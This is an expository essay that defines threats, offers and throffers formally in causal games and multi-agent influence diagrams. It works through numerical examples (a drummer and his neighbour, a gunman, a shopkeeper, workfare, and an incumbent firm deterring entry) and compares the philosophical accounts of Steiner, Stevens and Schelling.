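# Threats and offers in causal games: formal definitions and the test of the recipient's welfare

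## Games, causal graphs and what it means to make a proposal

A threat and an offer are both proposals in which one agent, the proposer, makes its own future action depend on a choice that another agent, the recipient, has yet to make. People rarely confuse the two in ordinary conversation, but writing a rule that sorts them correctly is much harder. One obvious rule is that a threat makes the recipient worse off and an offer makes the recipient better off. Testing this rule properly requires a model that specifies what the recipient's welfare is compared with and when it is judged. Causal games, a formalism that combines game theory with the mathematics of cause and effect, are well suited to building such a model.

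A man plays the drums, and his neighbour would like a quiet evening. She could tell him, "If you play tonight, I will break your window," or "If you don't play tonight, I will cook you dinner." Almost anyone would call the first a threat and the second an offer.

Both sentences have the form "if you do this, I will do that", so neither their grammar nor the presence of a negative shows which is a threat and which is an offer. Each expresses a plan with two branches, one for the case where the recipient complies (does what the proposer asks) and one for the case where he refuses, and a speaker usually mentions only one of them. "If you play, there will be no dinner" describes the same plan as the dinner sentence but sounds rather menacing, while "leave the drums alone and your window stays in one piece" sounds almost friendly. Facts outside the sentence matter too. If the neighbour cooks for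 the drummer every Thursday anyway, and today is Thursday, then her sentence about dinner means that he will lose a meal he was counting on if he drums.

### Strategies and equilibria

Suppose an evening of drumming is worth 2 to the drummer, a dinner is worth 4, and a broken window is worth −10. Quiet is worth 3 to the neighbour, and either breaking the window or cooking is worth −1 to her. He moves first, she sees what he did, and then she responds. This gives a game tree with six endpoints.

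| Drummer | Neighbour | Utility to drummer | Utility to neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays quiet | does nothing | 0 | 3 |
| stays quiet | breaks window | −10 | 2 |
| stays quiet | cooks dinner | 4 | 2 |
| plays | does nothing | 2 | 0 |
| plays | breaks window | −8 | −1 |
| plays | cooks dinner | 6 | −1 |

*Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) defines a strategy as a complete plan that gives a move for every situation the player might face. The drummer has two strategies. The neighbour has nine, because she chooses one of three responses to quiet and one of three responses to drumming. When a game involves chance or randomised play, players compare strategies by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities.

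In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one such equilibrium, the neighbour plans to break the window if he plays and to do nothing if he stays quiet, and he stays quiet. Playing would lower his payoff from 0 to −8, and she already has 3, her highest possible payoff. This equilibrium is odd, though, because if he did play, the noise would already have happened, and breaking the window would only lower her payoff from 0 to −1.

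The standard fix is subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning (roughly) every part of the tree that can be cut off and treated as a game in its own right. Vonk and colleagues say its main use is to exclude non-credible threats, which a rational player would have no reason to carry out when the time came. We find the equilibrium by working backwards. Whatever he has done, the neighbour does best by doing nothing, so he plays, and they end with 2 and 0. Unlike the window plan, the dinner plan is not even a Nash equilibrium, because once he has kept quiet she gains 1 by not cooking.

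### From the tree to a causal graph

Game trees quickly become unwieldy, and they don't show clearly what causes what. In 2003 Koller and Milch proposed a more compact representation, the multi-agent influence diagram. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) compares the two on a hiring problem that goes back to the economist Michael Spence. A worker is either hard-working or lazy by temperament. She knows which, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees whether she has a degree but not her temperament, and decides whether to hire her. The tree needs four nodes for the firm's decision, one for each combination of temperament and education, plus dotted lines to mark which nodes the firm cannot tell apart. The influence diagram needs only one node for that decision.

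The diagram has a chance variable for temperament, a decision variable for each agent (education for the worker, hiring for the firm) and a utility variable for each agent. An arrow into a decision variable shows what the agent knows when making that decision. The worker sees her temperament and the firm sees the degree, so one arrow runs from temperament to education and another from education to hiring. No arrow runs from temperament to hiring because the firm can't see the worker's temperament, which the tree shows with dotted lines. Arrows into chance and utility variables show dependence. The worker's utility depends on temperament, education and hiring, while the firm's depends only on temperament and hiring, because the firm has no interest in the degree itself.

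The diagram does not specify how agents choose their actions. For each of its decisions, an agent adopts a decision rule, which gives the probability of each action for every combination of values the agent might observe. An agent's policy is the set of all its decision rules. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram is an ordinary network of random variables, and we can compute expected utilities from it.

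Such a diagram becomes a causal game when its arrows are read more strictly. Lewis Hammond and others introduced causal games in 2023. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) restate the requirement that, whatever policies the agents choose, the resulting network must correctly predict the effects of setting a variable from outside. Setting a variable cuts the arrows into it and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Much of the interest in these models comes from people who want to analyse AI systems, but the definition is not specific to machines.

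Mishra and colleagues assign payoffs to the hiring problem. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and going to university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If the firm thinks an applicant is hard-working with probability q, its expected payoff is 3q − 2(1 − q) from hiring and −q from rejecting, so it prefers to hire when q is above one third.

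Now suppose that only one applicant in four is hard-working. The game then has at least two equilibria. In one, the firm rejects everybody, with or without a degree, so nobody studies. In another, all hard workers study, lazy workers study with probability 2/3, and the firm hires graduates with probability 2/5 and nobody else. These probabilities make lazy workers indifferent about studying and the firm indifferent about hiring a graduate, so neither has a reason to change.

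A second graph, the mechanised graph, shows that each agent's best rule depends on the other's. For every variable in the game, it adds a node for the mechanism that determines that variable. The mechanism is a decision rule for a decision, and a probability distribution for a chance or utility variable. An arrow runs from a mechanism to a decision rule whenever the choice of best rule can depend on that mechanism. In the hiring game, the worker's rule has arrows from the distribution of temperaments, her own utility and the firm's rule. It has no arrow from the firm's utility, because once she knows how the firm will act, knowing why doesn't help her choose her rule. The firm's rule has the matching arrows, including one from the worker's rule, so the two rules form a loop.

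### Causal questions with agents in them

Three kinds of question come up, and they have different answers even in this small game. Stay with the livelier equilibrium.

Prediction uses one fact to estimate the probability of another. For example, learning that an applicant has a degree raises the probability that she is hard-working from one quarter to one third, because hard workers study more often.

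Suppose the government intervenes by sending every applicant to university. Temperament no longer influences who gets a degree, so the degree carries no information, and the chance that a graduate is hard-working falls back to one quarter. If the firm still hires graduates at a rate of 2/5, a randomly chosen applicant's expected payoff is 5 × 2/5 − 1.75 = 0.25, where 1.75 is the average study cost.

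A counterfactual starts from what actually happened. For example, we can ask how an applicant who did not study would have done if she had. In this equilibrium only lazy workers skip university, so she must be lazy, and her cost of studying would have been 2. Her expected utility would have been 0, no better than what she got. This differs from the 0.25 for a random applicant because we still take her to be lazy when we imagine her studying.

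All this assumed that the firm did not react. If it learns of the government's scheme before it sets its hiring rule, it will see that graduates are now hard-working with probability only 1/4, below its threshold of 1/3, and hire none of them. The same intervention therefore gives a hiring rate of 2/5 if the firm does not react and 0 if it does. For this reason, causal games distinguish post-policy interventions, which happen after the agents have fixed their policies, from pre-policy interventions, which happen before, so the agents can adapt.

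In real cases, some agents can often see an intervention that others cannot. For example, a worker may have a rival job offer that the firm does not know about, while the firm has a new, undisclosed hiring quota. Mishra and colleagues extend the theory to such cases by letting each agent respond to the interventions it can see. They also prove that any intervention can be broken down into four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing a variable.

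When a game has two equilibria, the question "Would a hard worker ever get this job?" may have no single answer. Here, she might get it in one equilibrium and never gets it in the other, so we have to ask whether something holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. To compare a game before and after a change, Mishra and colleagues at one point require the worst equilibrium after the intervention to be at least as good as the best one before it. This standard is demanding, but a weaker one may be met only because of which equilibria are compared. The same problem arises for the claim that a proposal "lowers the recipient's welfare" in a game with several equilibria.

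Other groups have combined causal models and games in different ways. In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) start from a causal model and construct a game whose moves are interventions on the agents' variables. In *Counterfactual Rationality*, Maiti, Jain and Bareinboim model agents who can act on impulse, choose deliberately, or notice the impulse and use it as information. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner gets −1.9 from deliberate play, but 0 if both do the opposite of their impulse. Maiti and colleagues object that the 2023 causal games cannot represent impulse and leave out hidden factors that influence both an agent's choice and its result. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim (2026) extend the approach to games with many steps. The objection about impulse would matter for a recipient who panics, but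 a proposal in the usual sense is aimed at deliberate choice, and for that the 2023 model seems to be enough.

### A proposal as a policy the recipient can see

In the drummer example, the causal game has two decisions, his and hers, with an information arrow from his to hers because she hears whether he plays. Her decision rule therefore gives a response to drumming and a response to quiet, which is the two-branch plan behind "if you do, I will". So a proposal can be modelled as the proposer's choice of a conditional policy, which the recipient observes before acting.

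The nearest published model is Mishra and colleagues' treatment of commitment, in which an agent binds itself in advance. They represent commitment as an intervention that fixes the leader's decision rule before the other player, the follower, chooses. In their example, one of the leader's actions is better for her whatever the follower does. Without commitment, she takes it and gets a payoff of 2. If she visibly binds herself to the other action, the follower's best reply changes and she gets 3. To model a proposal, we only need to let the leader's rule vary with what the recipient does.

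In the mechanised graph, an arrow normally runs from the neighbour's utility to her decision rule, because what she will do depends on what she will want at the time. The drummer can therefore ignore her talk of windows. The binding fixes her rule and removes that arrow, so he has to take the rule as given and choose his best reply to it.

| Neighbour's rule | His utility if quiet | His utility if he plays | What he does | Result (his, hers) |
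|---|---|---|---|---|
| no proposal: does nothing either way | 0 | 2 | plays | 2, 0 |
| breaks the window if he plays | 0 | −8 | stays quiet | 0, 3 |
| cooks dinner if he stays quiet | 4 | 2 | stays quiet | 4, 2 |

The table covers two kinds of causal question. For each option a, it gives v(a), his expected utility with the proposal in force when we fix his choice at a and leave her rule unchanged. The last column gives the result when we let him adapt to her rule, as in a pre-policy intervention.

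The rule can influence him only if he sees it. If she resolves to break the window without telling him, and keeps to it, he plays as usual, and they end with −8 and −1 instead of 0 and 3. Vonk and colleagues give another example, in which a defender is either ready to retaliate or bluffing, and an adversary either attacks or holds back. If the adversary attacks a defender who is ready to retaliate, both sides lose 1,000. When they choose without seeing each other's move, there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one with deterrence and one with an attack. When the adversary can see the defender's choice first, deterrence is the only subgame perfect outcome.

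The framework also covers bluffing, where the recipient is shown an intervention that is undone after he chooses. Mishra and colleagues give the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which both players, Alice and Bob, normally defect and serve two years each. Alice is told that mutual cooperation will now set both prisoners free, but the change is reversed before Bob decides. If she then cooperates half the time while Bob defects, their expected total jail time rises from 4 years to 4.5.

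The modeller also has to choose whether to represent making the proposal as a decision. Vonk and colleagues point out that their deterrence game models only the readiness to follow through as a decision, not the act of threatening. Similarly, when the proposer's rule is fixed from outside, nobody in the game chooses to make the proposal. This is fine for judging a given proposal, wise or foolish. To predict which proposal somebody will make, one adds a decision variable for the announcement, whose possible values are the nine rules. One arrow runs from it to the recipient's decision, because he hears the announcement, and another to the proposer's response, because the announcement binds her. In the drummer's case, she would announce the window rule, which brings her 3, rather than the dinner rule, which brings her 2.

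To model the Thursday dinners, suppose the neighbour enjoys the company on Thursdays, so that cooking adds 1 to her payoff instead of subtracting 1. With no proposal, she cooks whatever he does, so he plays and gets 6. Now suppose she announces the rule from the last row of the table, that she will cook dinner if he stays quiet and not if he plays. He stays quiet and gets 4, as he did on an ordinary evening, but this is now 2 less than he would get without the proposal instead of 2 more.

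## The gunman and the shopkeeper: defining a threat and an offer

The neighbour's dinner plan leaves the drummer 2 better off on an ordinary evening and 2 worse off on a Thursday, although she announces the same plan both times. A definition of threats and offers therefore has to compare what the recipient gets under the proposal with what he would have got without it.

Causal games seem well suited to such a definition. A 2022 poster on the framework listed threats and offers among the concepts that researchers could define with it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines blame, intent and several kinds of incentive, but not threats or offers. For example, it defines an agent's degree of blame for an event as the amount by which the agent's action made the event more probable than some alternative action would have, scaled down if the alternative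 would have been worse for the agent. In the paper's example, a robot breaks something one time in three when it moves quickly and never when it moves slowly. Moving slowly would have been no worse for the robot, so if it moves quickly, its degree of blame for a breakage is 1/3.

Later work on the framework seems to leave the gap open, though a definition may exist elsewhere. *Causality and Strategic Reasoning* (Fox, 2024), an Oxford thesis, discusses threats in the sense of non-credible threats, which subgame perfect equilibrium rules out. By spring 2025 the Causal Incentives Working Group, to which several of these researchers belong, listed papers defining deception, intent, harm and human control, but none on threats and offers. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines coercion only in words, as changing the incentives attached to an agent's options "by threatening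 and imposing costs". It does cite work by Karbing and others from the same year on how language-model agents reason about threats and offers.

Other fields have partial formal definitions. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) writes an offer as an arrow from player A to player B labelled δ/σ, which means that A will pay B δ after the game if B plays the strategy σ. The offer binds A, but B can still play something else. Because δ is a payment from A to B, the notation has no natural way to express a threat. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) uses the same arrow and points out that such offers only work when one player can transfer some payoff to the other. This is possible with money, but a gunman doesn't gain the health that his victim loses.

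*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) formally defines a threat, but does so to single out Nash equilibria that are free of threats, which is again the issue of credibility. An online post, *extortion and trade negotiations*, is closer to the gunman case. It starts from a default outcome, which one player can leave alone or try to change by making a threat. The victim can surrender or resist, and if the victim resists, the first player can carry out the threat or drop it. For a true threat, surrender must be worse for the victim than the default, and carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than both the default and dropping it. The threat is extortion if carrying it out would also leave the victim worse off than the default. According to the post, without that last condition, ordinary trade negotiations are a series of threats, since each side keeps hinting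 that it will walk away.

Some uses of "threat" involve no proposal. *Credible Threats* (2025) mainly uses the word for a kind of message, but notes that it can also mean a dangerous feature of a situation, such as another player's option to hurt you. *Is that a threat?* divides the threats people make with words into conditional, categorical and covert ones. Only the conditional threat plainly has the two branches of a proposal.

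### Two tests

The published parts are enough to build two tests for causal games. Let D be the recipient's choice, U his utility, and Π the node of the mechanised graph that holds the proposer's decision rule. Write ρ for the rule she announces and β for the rule she would follow if she made no proposal. Mishra and colleagues represent commitment by setting a decision rule from outside, and the same operation can put either ρ or β in place. Then, for each option a,

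v(a) = E[U | do(Π = ρ), do(D = a)]

v0(a) = E[U | do(Π = β), do(D = a)]

where E stands for expected value and "do" for setting something from outside. The first line is what he can expect from option a with the proposal in force, and the second is what he can expect from the same option at the baseline.

The option test applies to each option separately. A proposal is a threat if v(refuse) < v0(refuse) and an offer if v(comply) > v0(comply), so it can be both.

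The intervention on D is post-policy, meaning that it comes after the rules are in place, so nobody revises a rule because of it. Setting D cuts the arrows into D but keeps the arrow from D to the proposer's decision, so she still sees what the recipient does and responds as her rule prescribes. For this test, it doesn't matter whether the recipient has heard the proposal, because we have fixed his choice.

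In the overall test, the recipient sees the proposer's rule before choosing his own. Let W be his expected utility after do(Π = ρ), and W0 his expected utility after do(Π = β). A proposal is a threat if W < W0 and an offer if W > W0.

This uses a pre-policy intervention. Hammond and colleagues explain the difference as one of order: for a pre-policy intervention we change the game and then solve it, and for a post-policy intervention we solve the game and then change it. With a single recipient the solving is easy. Once we fix the proposer's rule he faces an ordinary decision, so W is simply the larger of v(comply) and v(refuse), and W0 the larger of v0(comply) and v0(refuse). He may have several equally good options, but they all give him the same W, so the trouble with multiple equilibria does not arise. (It can come back through β, if the game without the proposal has more than one equilibrium.)

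A gunman stops a man in the street and says, "Your wallet or I shoot." The wallet has 10 in it, and being shot is worth −100 to the man. If nobody had stopped him, his payoff would have been 0 for keeping the wallet and −10 for giving it to a stranger, so he would have kept it.

The shopkeeper asks 10 for a good that is worth 15 to the customer. The customer complies by paying 10. Under the proposal, the customer then gets the good, for a net gain of 5. At the baseline, the shopkeeper has promised nothing, so a customer who pays 10 loses 10.

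| | v0(refuse) | v0(comply) | v(refuse) | v(comply) | W0 | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunman | 0 | −10 | −100 | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Shopkeeper | 0 | −10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gunman lowers the value of refusing by 100 and leaves the value of complying unchanged, so his proposal is a pure threat. The shopkeeper raises the value of complying by 15 and leaves the value of refusing unchanged, so this proposal is a pure offer. The overall test gives the same classifications, since −10 is below 0 and 5 is above it.

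The option test requires the shopkeeper's −10, though it may look like a trick because nobody thinks of a shopping trip as a choice between keeping money and throwing it away. The test compares the same act with and without the proposal, so we have to describe the act without including the proposer's response. We can use "pay 10" but not "buy the good", which includes the shopkeeper's half of the bargain and so has no counterpart at the baseline. The overall test compares only two totals, so the options don't need to match in this way.

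Hammond and colleagues apply the second type of calculation to British home insurance. Insurers were charging renewing customers more than new ones, and the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, proposed to ban this. In a model with two insurers, the ban reduced the customer's expected utility from 52 to 23.12. The authority had expected customers to gain, but in the model more than a quarter of them never switch and the rest find switching costly, so insurers who must charge everyone the same price do best by setting a high one. When Hammond and colleagues combined the ban with a second measure that removed the cost of switching, the customer's utility rose to 72. A ban isn't a proposal, because it doesn't depend on what the customer does, but the example uses the same comparison between W and W0 and shows why we have to let the agents adapt before computing W.

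### What behaviour cannot reveal

In the model, a threatened man behaves the same way as a man with a good offer. Watching how people respond therefore can't replace the baseline as a way to identify threats.

Suppose that, instead of pulling a gun, a stranger offers the man 100 for his wallet. Refusing now gives the man 0 and complying gives him 100 − 10 = 90, so complying is better by 90. With the gunman, refusing gives −100 and complying gives −10, so the difference is also 90. Each of the man's payoffs is 100 higher with the stranger than with the gunman.

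More generally, if we add a constant k to the recipient's utility at every outcome of any game with a proposal in force, the expected utility of each of his policies rises by exactly k, so his best responses stay the same. The other agents' utilities don't change, so neither do their best responses. The game therefore has the same equilibria as before. This also holds if the recipient makes mistakes, provided that his chance of a mistake depends only on the differences in expected utility between his options. So we can't infer k from any record of what he does under the proposal, however long.

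But the label does depend on k. In the table below, both of the gunman's payoffs increase by k, while the baseline stays at 0 for refusing and −10 for complying.

| k | v(comply) | v(refuse) | Option test | Overall test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −100 | threatens | threat |
| 5 | −5 | −95 | threatens and offers | threat |
| 10 | 0 | −90 | threatens and offers | neither |
| 50 | 40 | −50 | threatens and offers | offer |
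| 100 | 90 | 0 | offers | offer |

The man hands over his wallet in every row.

Mishra and colleagues make the same point with a two-player example. In their prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners defect and serve two years each. They imagine a sadistic designer who wants longer sentences and raises the penalty for mutual defection to three years each. Both prisoners still defect, because a prisoner who cooperates while the other defects gets five years. The designer can raise the penalty to just under five years each without changing what either prisoner does. The total sentence then rises from four years to nearly ten, and an observer who saw only the prisoners' moves could not tell that anything had changed.

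The philosopher Hillel Steiner made a similar point in the 1970s. He held that threats and offers enter a person's deliberation in the same way, and that the force of a proposal depends only on the size of the difference between the results of complying and refusing. An offer can therefore put as much pressure on someone as a threat. If that is right, saying that someone "had no real choice" doesn't show that he was threatened, since it is equally true of the man who gets 100 for a wallet with 10 in it.

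The man's behaviour does reveal the difference if he can see who is waiting at the corner before he turns into the street. He will avoid the gunman but cross the road to meet the collector. This choice is informative because the baseline is now one of his options. He gets W0 if he stays away and W if he goes on. Most recipients can't choose whether to receive a proposal, so somebody has to infer from other evidence what would have happened without it.

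### One rational recipient

The two tests agree on the gunman and the shopkeeper. With a single rational recipient, a pure threat never raises W above W0 and a pure offer never lowers W below W0, so the tests can never classify either one in opposite ways.

For the first half, let a be the option he picks with the threat in force. A pure threat improves no option, so v(a) ≤ v0(a). And W0 is the largest of the baseline values, so v0(a) ≤ W0. Putting these together,

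W = v(a) ≤ v0(a) ≤ W0.

For the second half, let b be the option he would have picked at the baseline. A pure offer worsens nothing, and W is the largest value he can get with the offer in force, so

W0 = v0(b) ≤ v(b) ≤ W.

The proof works for any number of options. It also works if he observes something before choosing, in which case a and b stand for decision rules instead of single acts.

The inequalities are not strict, and the two tests give different results when W equals W0. A pure threat leaves W unchanged if it leaves at least one of the recipient's original best options unaffected. Suppose a man is walking home and someone shouts, "Go home or I'll shoot!" Refusing is now much worse for him, so this is a threat by the option test. But he goes home as he would have anyway, so W equals W0 and the overall test shows no change.

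A pure offer leaves W unchanged when the option it improves still isn't good enough to choose. If the shopkeeper asks 20 for the good worth 15, paying is worth −5 with the proposal and −20 without it, so this is an offer by the option test. The customer keeps his money, so W and W0 are both 0, and by the overall test the proposal is neither a threat nor an offer. The option test seems to match ordinary usage in both examples. People still call an offer an offer when it is rejected, and they would say that a man who shouts that he will shoot you has threatened you even if you had no plans to disobey.

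The result also requires the recipient to be rational. Suppose the shopkeeper's good is worth 4, but the customer believes it is worth 15. He pays 10 for it and ends up with −6. The proposal improved the option of paying (from −10 to −6) and made no option worse, so it was a pure offer, but it left him worse off than if he had stayed at home.

Hammond and colleagues use a "rationality relation" to describe how each agent in a causal game chooses. This need not be maximisation, and they mention agents who settle for a policy within some margin ε of the best one. For such a recipient, a weaker result holds. A pure offer can lower his expected utility by at most ε, and a pure threat can raise it by at most ε. With the offer in force he gets at least W − ε, which is at least W0 − ε, and at the baseline he could not have got more than W0. The argument for threats is the same in reverse.

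With several recipients even perfect rationality is not enough, because a proposal can also change what the others do.

### Throffers

The middle rows of the table of shifted payoffs contain proposals that both punish refusal and reward compliance. Steiner coined the word "throffer" for them in a 1974–75 article and gave this example: "Kill this man and receive £100; fail to kill him and I'll kill you." He was thinking of the line in *The Godfather* about an offer that a man can't refuse, where the "offer" is a threat. But he was not satisfied with the idea that threats and offers differ only in whether the speaker promises a penalty or a benefit.

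In a milder case, a gangster wants a watch worth 10 to its owner. He says, "I'll give you 15 for it, and if you won't sell, I'll shoot you." At the baseline, keeping the watch gives the owner 0 and parting with it for nothing gives −10. Under the proposal, refusing gives −100 and complying gives 5. By the option test, the gangster makes both a threat and an offer, which seems right. But W is 5 and W0 is 0, so by the overall test he has made an offer.

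That verdict sounds wrong when a gun is involved, but the gun changes neither what the owner does nor what he gets. Without the gun, at the same price, he could refuse and get 0 or sell and get 5, so he would still sell.

This holds for any throffer with two options if refusing was the better one at the baseline. W0 is then v0(refuse), and the throffer pushes v(refuse) below that. So W can exceed W0 only if v(comply) does, in which case the reward alone would have been enough to make the recipient comply. If v(comply) is below W0, he would have turned down the reward on its own, and now he either complies because of the punishment or refuses and suffers it. The overall test therefore sorts throffers by whether the reward alone would have been enough. This is useful to know, but it is a different question from whether anyone made a threat, and it is also hard to answer. The philosopher Michael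 Rhodes thought it difficult or even impossible to tell which half of a throffer a person acts on, and the constant-shift argument supports his view, since the owner's behaviour under the throffer is the same either way.

Even if his price might be enough on its own, the gangster probably uses the gun because he doesn't know what the watch is worth to its owner. Suppose he offers 15 for a watch that is equally likely to be worth 10 to its owner or, for sentimental reasons, 30. Without the gun, the first owner sells and gains 5 while the second keeps his watch, for an average gain of 2.5. With the gun, both sell, and the first gains 5 while the second loses 15, for an average loss of 5. If we judge the proposal before knowing which owner the gangster will meet, adding the gun turns an offer into a threat. If we judge it afterwards, the same words are an offer to the first owner and a threat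 to the second.

Steiner's own account compares both results of a proposal with a single norm, the "normal and predictable course of events" if nobody had intervened. In the notation used here, he compares v(comply) and v(refuse) with W0. With an offer, complying is better than the norm and refusing is the same as the norm. With a threat, complying is worse than the norm and refusing is worse still. With a throffer, complying is better than the norm and refusing is worse.

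Robert Stevens replied in 1988 with a man who offers a farmer some beans for his cow and threatens to kill him if he won't trade. The farmer would rather keep his cow and be left alone than trade or be killed, so by Steiner's account this is a plain threat. Stevens thought it was a throffer, because the beans are worth something. He suggested comparing each act under the proposal with the same act without it: giving up the cow for beans with giving it up for nothing, and keeping the cow and dying with just keeping it. This is essentially the option test. If the cow is worth 50, the beans 1 and death −100, the accounts compare as follows.

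| Proposal | v(comply) | v(refuse) | Steiner | Stevens and option test | Overall test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wallet, or be shot | −10 | −100 | threat | threat | threat |
| pay 10 for a good worth 15 | 5 | 0 | offer | offer | offer |
| pay 20 for a good worth 15 | −5 | 0 | none of the three | offer | neither |
| sell the watch for 15, or be shot | 5 | −100 | throffer | throffer | offer |
| sell the cow for beans, or be killed | −49 | −100 | threat | throffer | threat |

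Stevens's version differs from the option test only in using what the proposer believes about the recipient's preferences, rather than the preferences themselves. In the causal games of Hammond and colleagues, everyone knows the game's parameters, so the proposer's beliefs about those preferences are correct. In other settings the proposer can be mistaken, for example by trying to bribe someone with a steak without knowing that they are vegetarian.

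In the beans example, Stevens seems right about the structure of the proposal, and Steiner seems right about what matters to the farmer. Under the option test, adding a single bean would turn a threat into a throffer, but it wouldn't make the farmer feel any better about the proposal.

Kristján Kristjánsson drew the line differently. He counts "If you fetch the paper, you'll get candy" as an offer, because the child might still get candy in some other way. He counts "If and only if you fetch the paper, you'll get candy" as a throffer, because the "only if" rules out any other way. Under the option test, the second proposal is a throffer only if the child had another way to get candy. Suppose candy is worth 4 to the child and there is one chance in four that her grandmother would have given her some anyway. Then v0(refuse) is 1, the "only if" lowers the value of refusing to 0, and the proposal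 contains a threat. If nobody else was going to give her candy, the "only if" takes nothing away, and the proposal is a pure offer.

Rhodes also held that a threat must be bad enough to frighten the recipient, whereas a proposal is an offer even if the recipient likes it only mildly. Neither test has such a threshold for threats, so both count a library's announcement of a one-penny fine for late books as a threat. The tests could easily require v(refuse) to fall by more than some minimum, but any particular minimum would be rather arbitrary.

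Throffers are common in public policy. Workfare schemes, for example, offer people on welfare work or education and cut their benefits if they decline. Robert Goodin criticised such schemes for presenting throffers to people on welfare, but Daniel Shapiro found his objections unconvincing. Suppose a benefit worth 100 falls to 60 for anyone who declines a training course. One claimant values the course at 30, so she attends and has 130. Another values it at −20, and he also attends, because 80 is better than 60. By the overall test, the state has made the first claimant an offer, because she ends up with more than the original 100, and has threatened the second, because he ends up with less.

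## The incumbent firm: threats, promises, warnings and commitment

The two welfare tests impose the announced rule from outside, which assumes that the proposer will do what she says. Game theorists usually begin by asking whether she would. In their standard example, one firm, the entrant, is deciding whether to enter a market that another firm, the incumbent, has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate it by sharing the market, which gives each firm 1, or fight a price war, which gives each −1.

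The incumbent announces, "If you enter, I will fight." The incumbent is the proposer, the entrant is the recipient, staying out is compliance and entering is refusal. If the entrant believes the announcement, it stays out, because a payoff of 0 is better than −1. As with the neighbour's threat to break the window, the two plans form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame perfect one.

If the entrant enters anyway, the incumbent gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates. An entrant that works this out will enter, and both firms get 1. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) gives cases like this as Reinhard Selten's reason for introducing the stricter equilibrium.

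Things change if the incumbent can bind itself to fight before the entrant decides.

| Incumbent | Entrant's payoff if it stays out | Entrant's payoff if it enters | What the entrant does | Result (entrant, incumbent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has made no commitment | 0 | 1 | enters | 1, 1 |
| has committed to fight | 0 | −1 | stays out | 0, 2 |

The incumbent doubles its own payoff by committing to give up an option. The commitment lowers the entrant's payoff from 1 to 0, so it is a threat by both tests.

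The incumbent can keep the entrant out without making a price war certain. If it commits to fight with probability f, entering is worth 1 − 2f to the entrant on average, so any f above 1/2 deters entry. If f is below 1/2, the entrant comes in and both firms average 1 − 2f, so a weak commitment to fight leaves both worse off than no commitment.

### Ways to bind oneself

The economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described many ways of making such a commitment. One is a contract with a third party in which the incumbent agrees to pay a penalty if it ever accommodates an entrant. Any penalty above 2 makes fighting the better choice after entry, and if the contract deters entry, the incumbent never has to pay it.

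The contract may not hold, though, if the entrant comes in anyway. Each firm would gain 2 by avoiding the price war, and the third party earns nothing from a price war, so it would probably cancel the penalty for a small fee. Schelling observed that once a threat has failed, both sides want to undo the commitment, although they may disagree about how.

Reputation can also make the incumbent's threat credible. Fighting one entrant lowers the incumbent's payoff by 2 compared with accommodating it, and each later entrant that stays away as a result raises it by 1. A price war is therefore worthwhile if it deters more than two later entrants. A research agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation on conflict between advanced AI systems also lists repeated dealings as a source of credibility. But if everyone knows which market is the last, the incumbent has no later entrants to deter there and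 will accommodate. It then has no reason to fight in the market before that, and so on back to the first. Selten's chain-store game is the classic version of this puzzle.

Schelling also suggested cutting a large threat into small ones. For example, someone who wants to stop a man from kicking a dog could threaten a modest punishment for each step the man takes towards it. The first few threats are believable because they would be only a small burden to carry out, and carrying them out makes the rest more believable.

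The recipient can use commitment too. If the entrant signs binding leases before the incumbent has committed to fight, a threat to fight can no longer keep it out, and it gets a payoff of 1. But if both firms commit at the same moment, they end up in a price war and get −1 each. Schelling advised showing stubbornness before the other side commits, because being out of town when the messenger arrives doesn't help if the threat is already binding.

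### What a commitment does to the other player

The example of commitment from Mishra and colleagues, in which the leader gains by binding itself, also shows how commitment affects the follower. The leader chooses T or B, and the follower chooses L or R without seeing the leader's action. The payoffs, with the follower's first, are (1, 2) for T and L, (0, 4) for T and R, (0, 1) for B and L, and (2, 3) for B and R. Without commitment they play T and L, because the leader does better with T whatever the follower chooses. The leader can also commit to a random choice.

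| Leader's rule | Follower's payoff from L | Follower's payoff from R | Result (follower, leader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no commitment: T | 1 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 2, 3 |
| T or B with equal probability | 0.5 | 1 | 1, 3.5 |
| T with probability 2/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67, 3.67 |

Mishra and colleagues point out that the commitment to B helps both players. They also show that the last row is the best the leader can do if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. But that row is the worst of the four for the follower. None of these commitments is conditional, so none is a proposal. We can still compare W with W0. The first commitment raises the follower's welfare, the second leaves it unchanged and the third lowers it, while the leader's payoff rises each time.

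If the leader secretly binds itself to B, the follower still plays L, and the leader gets 1 instead of 3. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, but that is the leader's payoff from T with L.)

Fixing a decision rule from outside represents a commitment that has already succeeded, without explaining how the leader achieved it. The penalty contract explains this because it changes the incumbent's utility in the mechanised graph and leaves the incumbent free to choose its own rule, which is now to fight.

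### Schelling's line between threats and warnings

For Schelling, a person makes a threat when she says that, in some contingency, she will do something she would clearly prefer not to do if the contingency arose. If she would want to do it anyway, he suggested calling her words a warning. Telling a trespasser "Leave or I'll call the police" is normally a warning, while "Leave or I'll shoot" is normally a threat.

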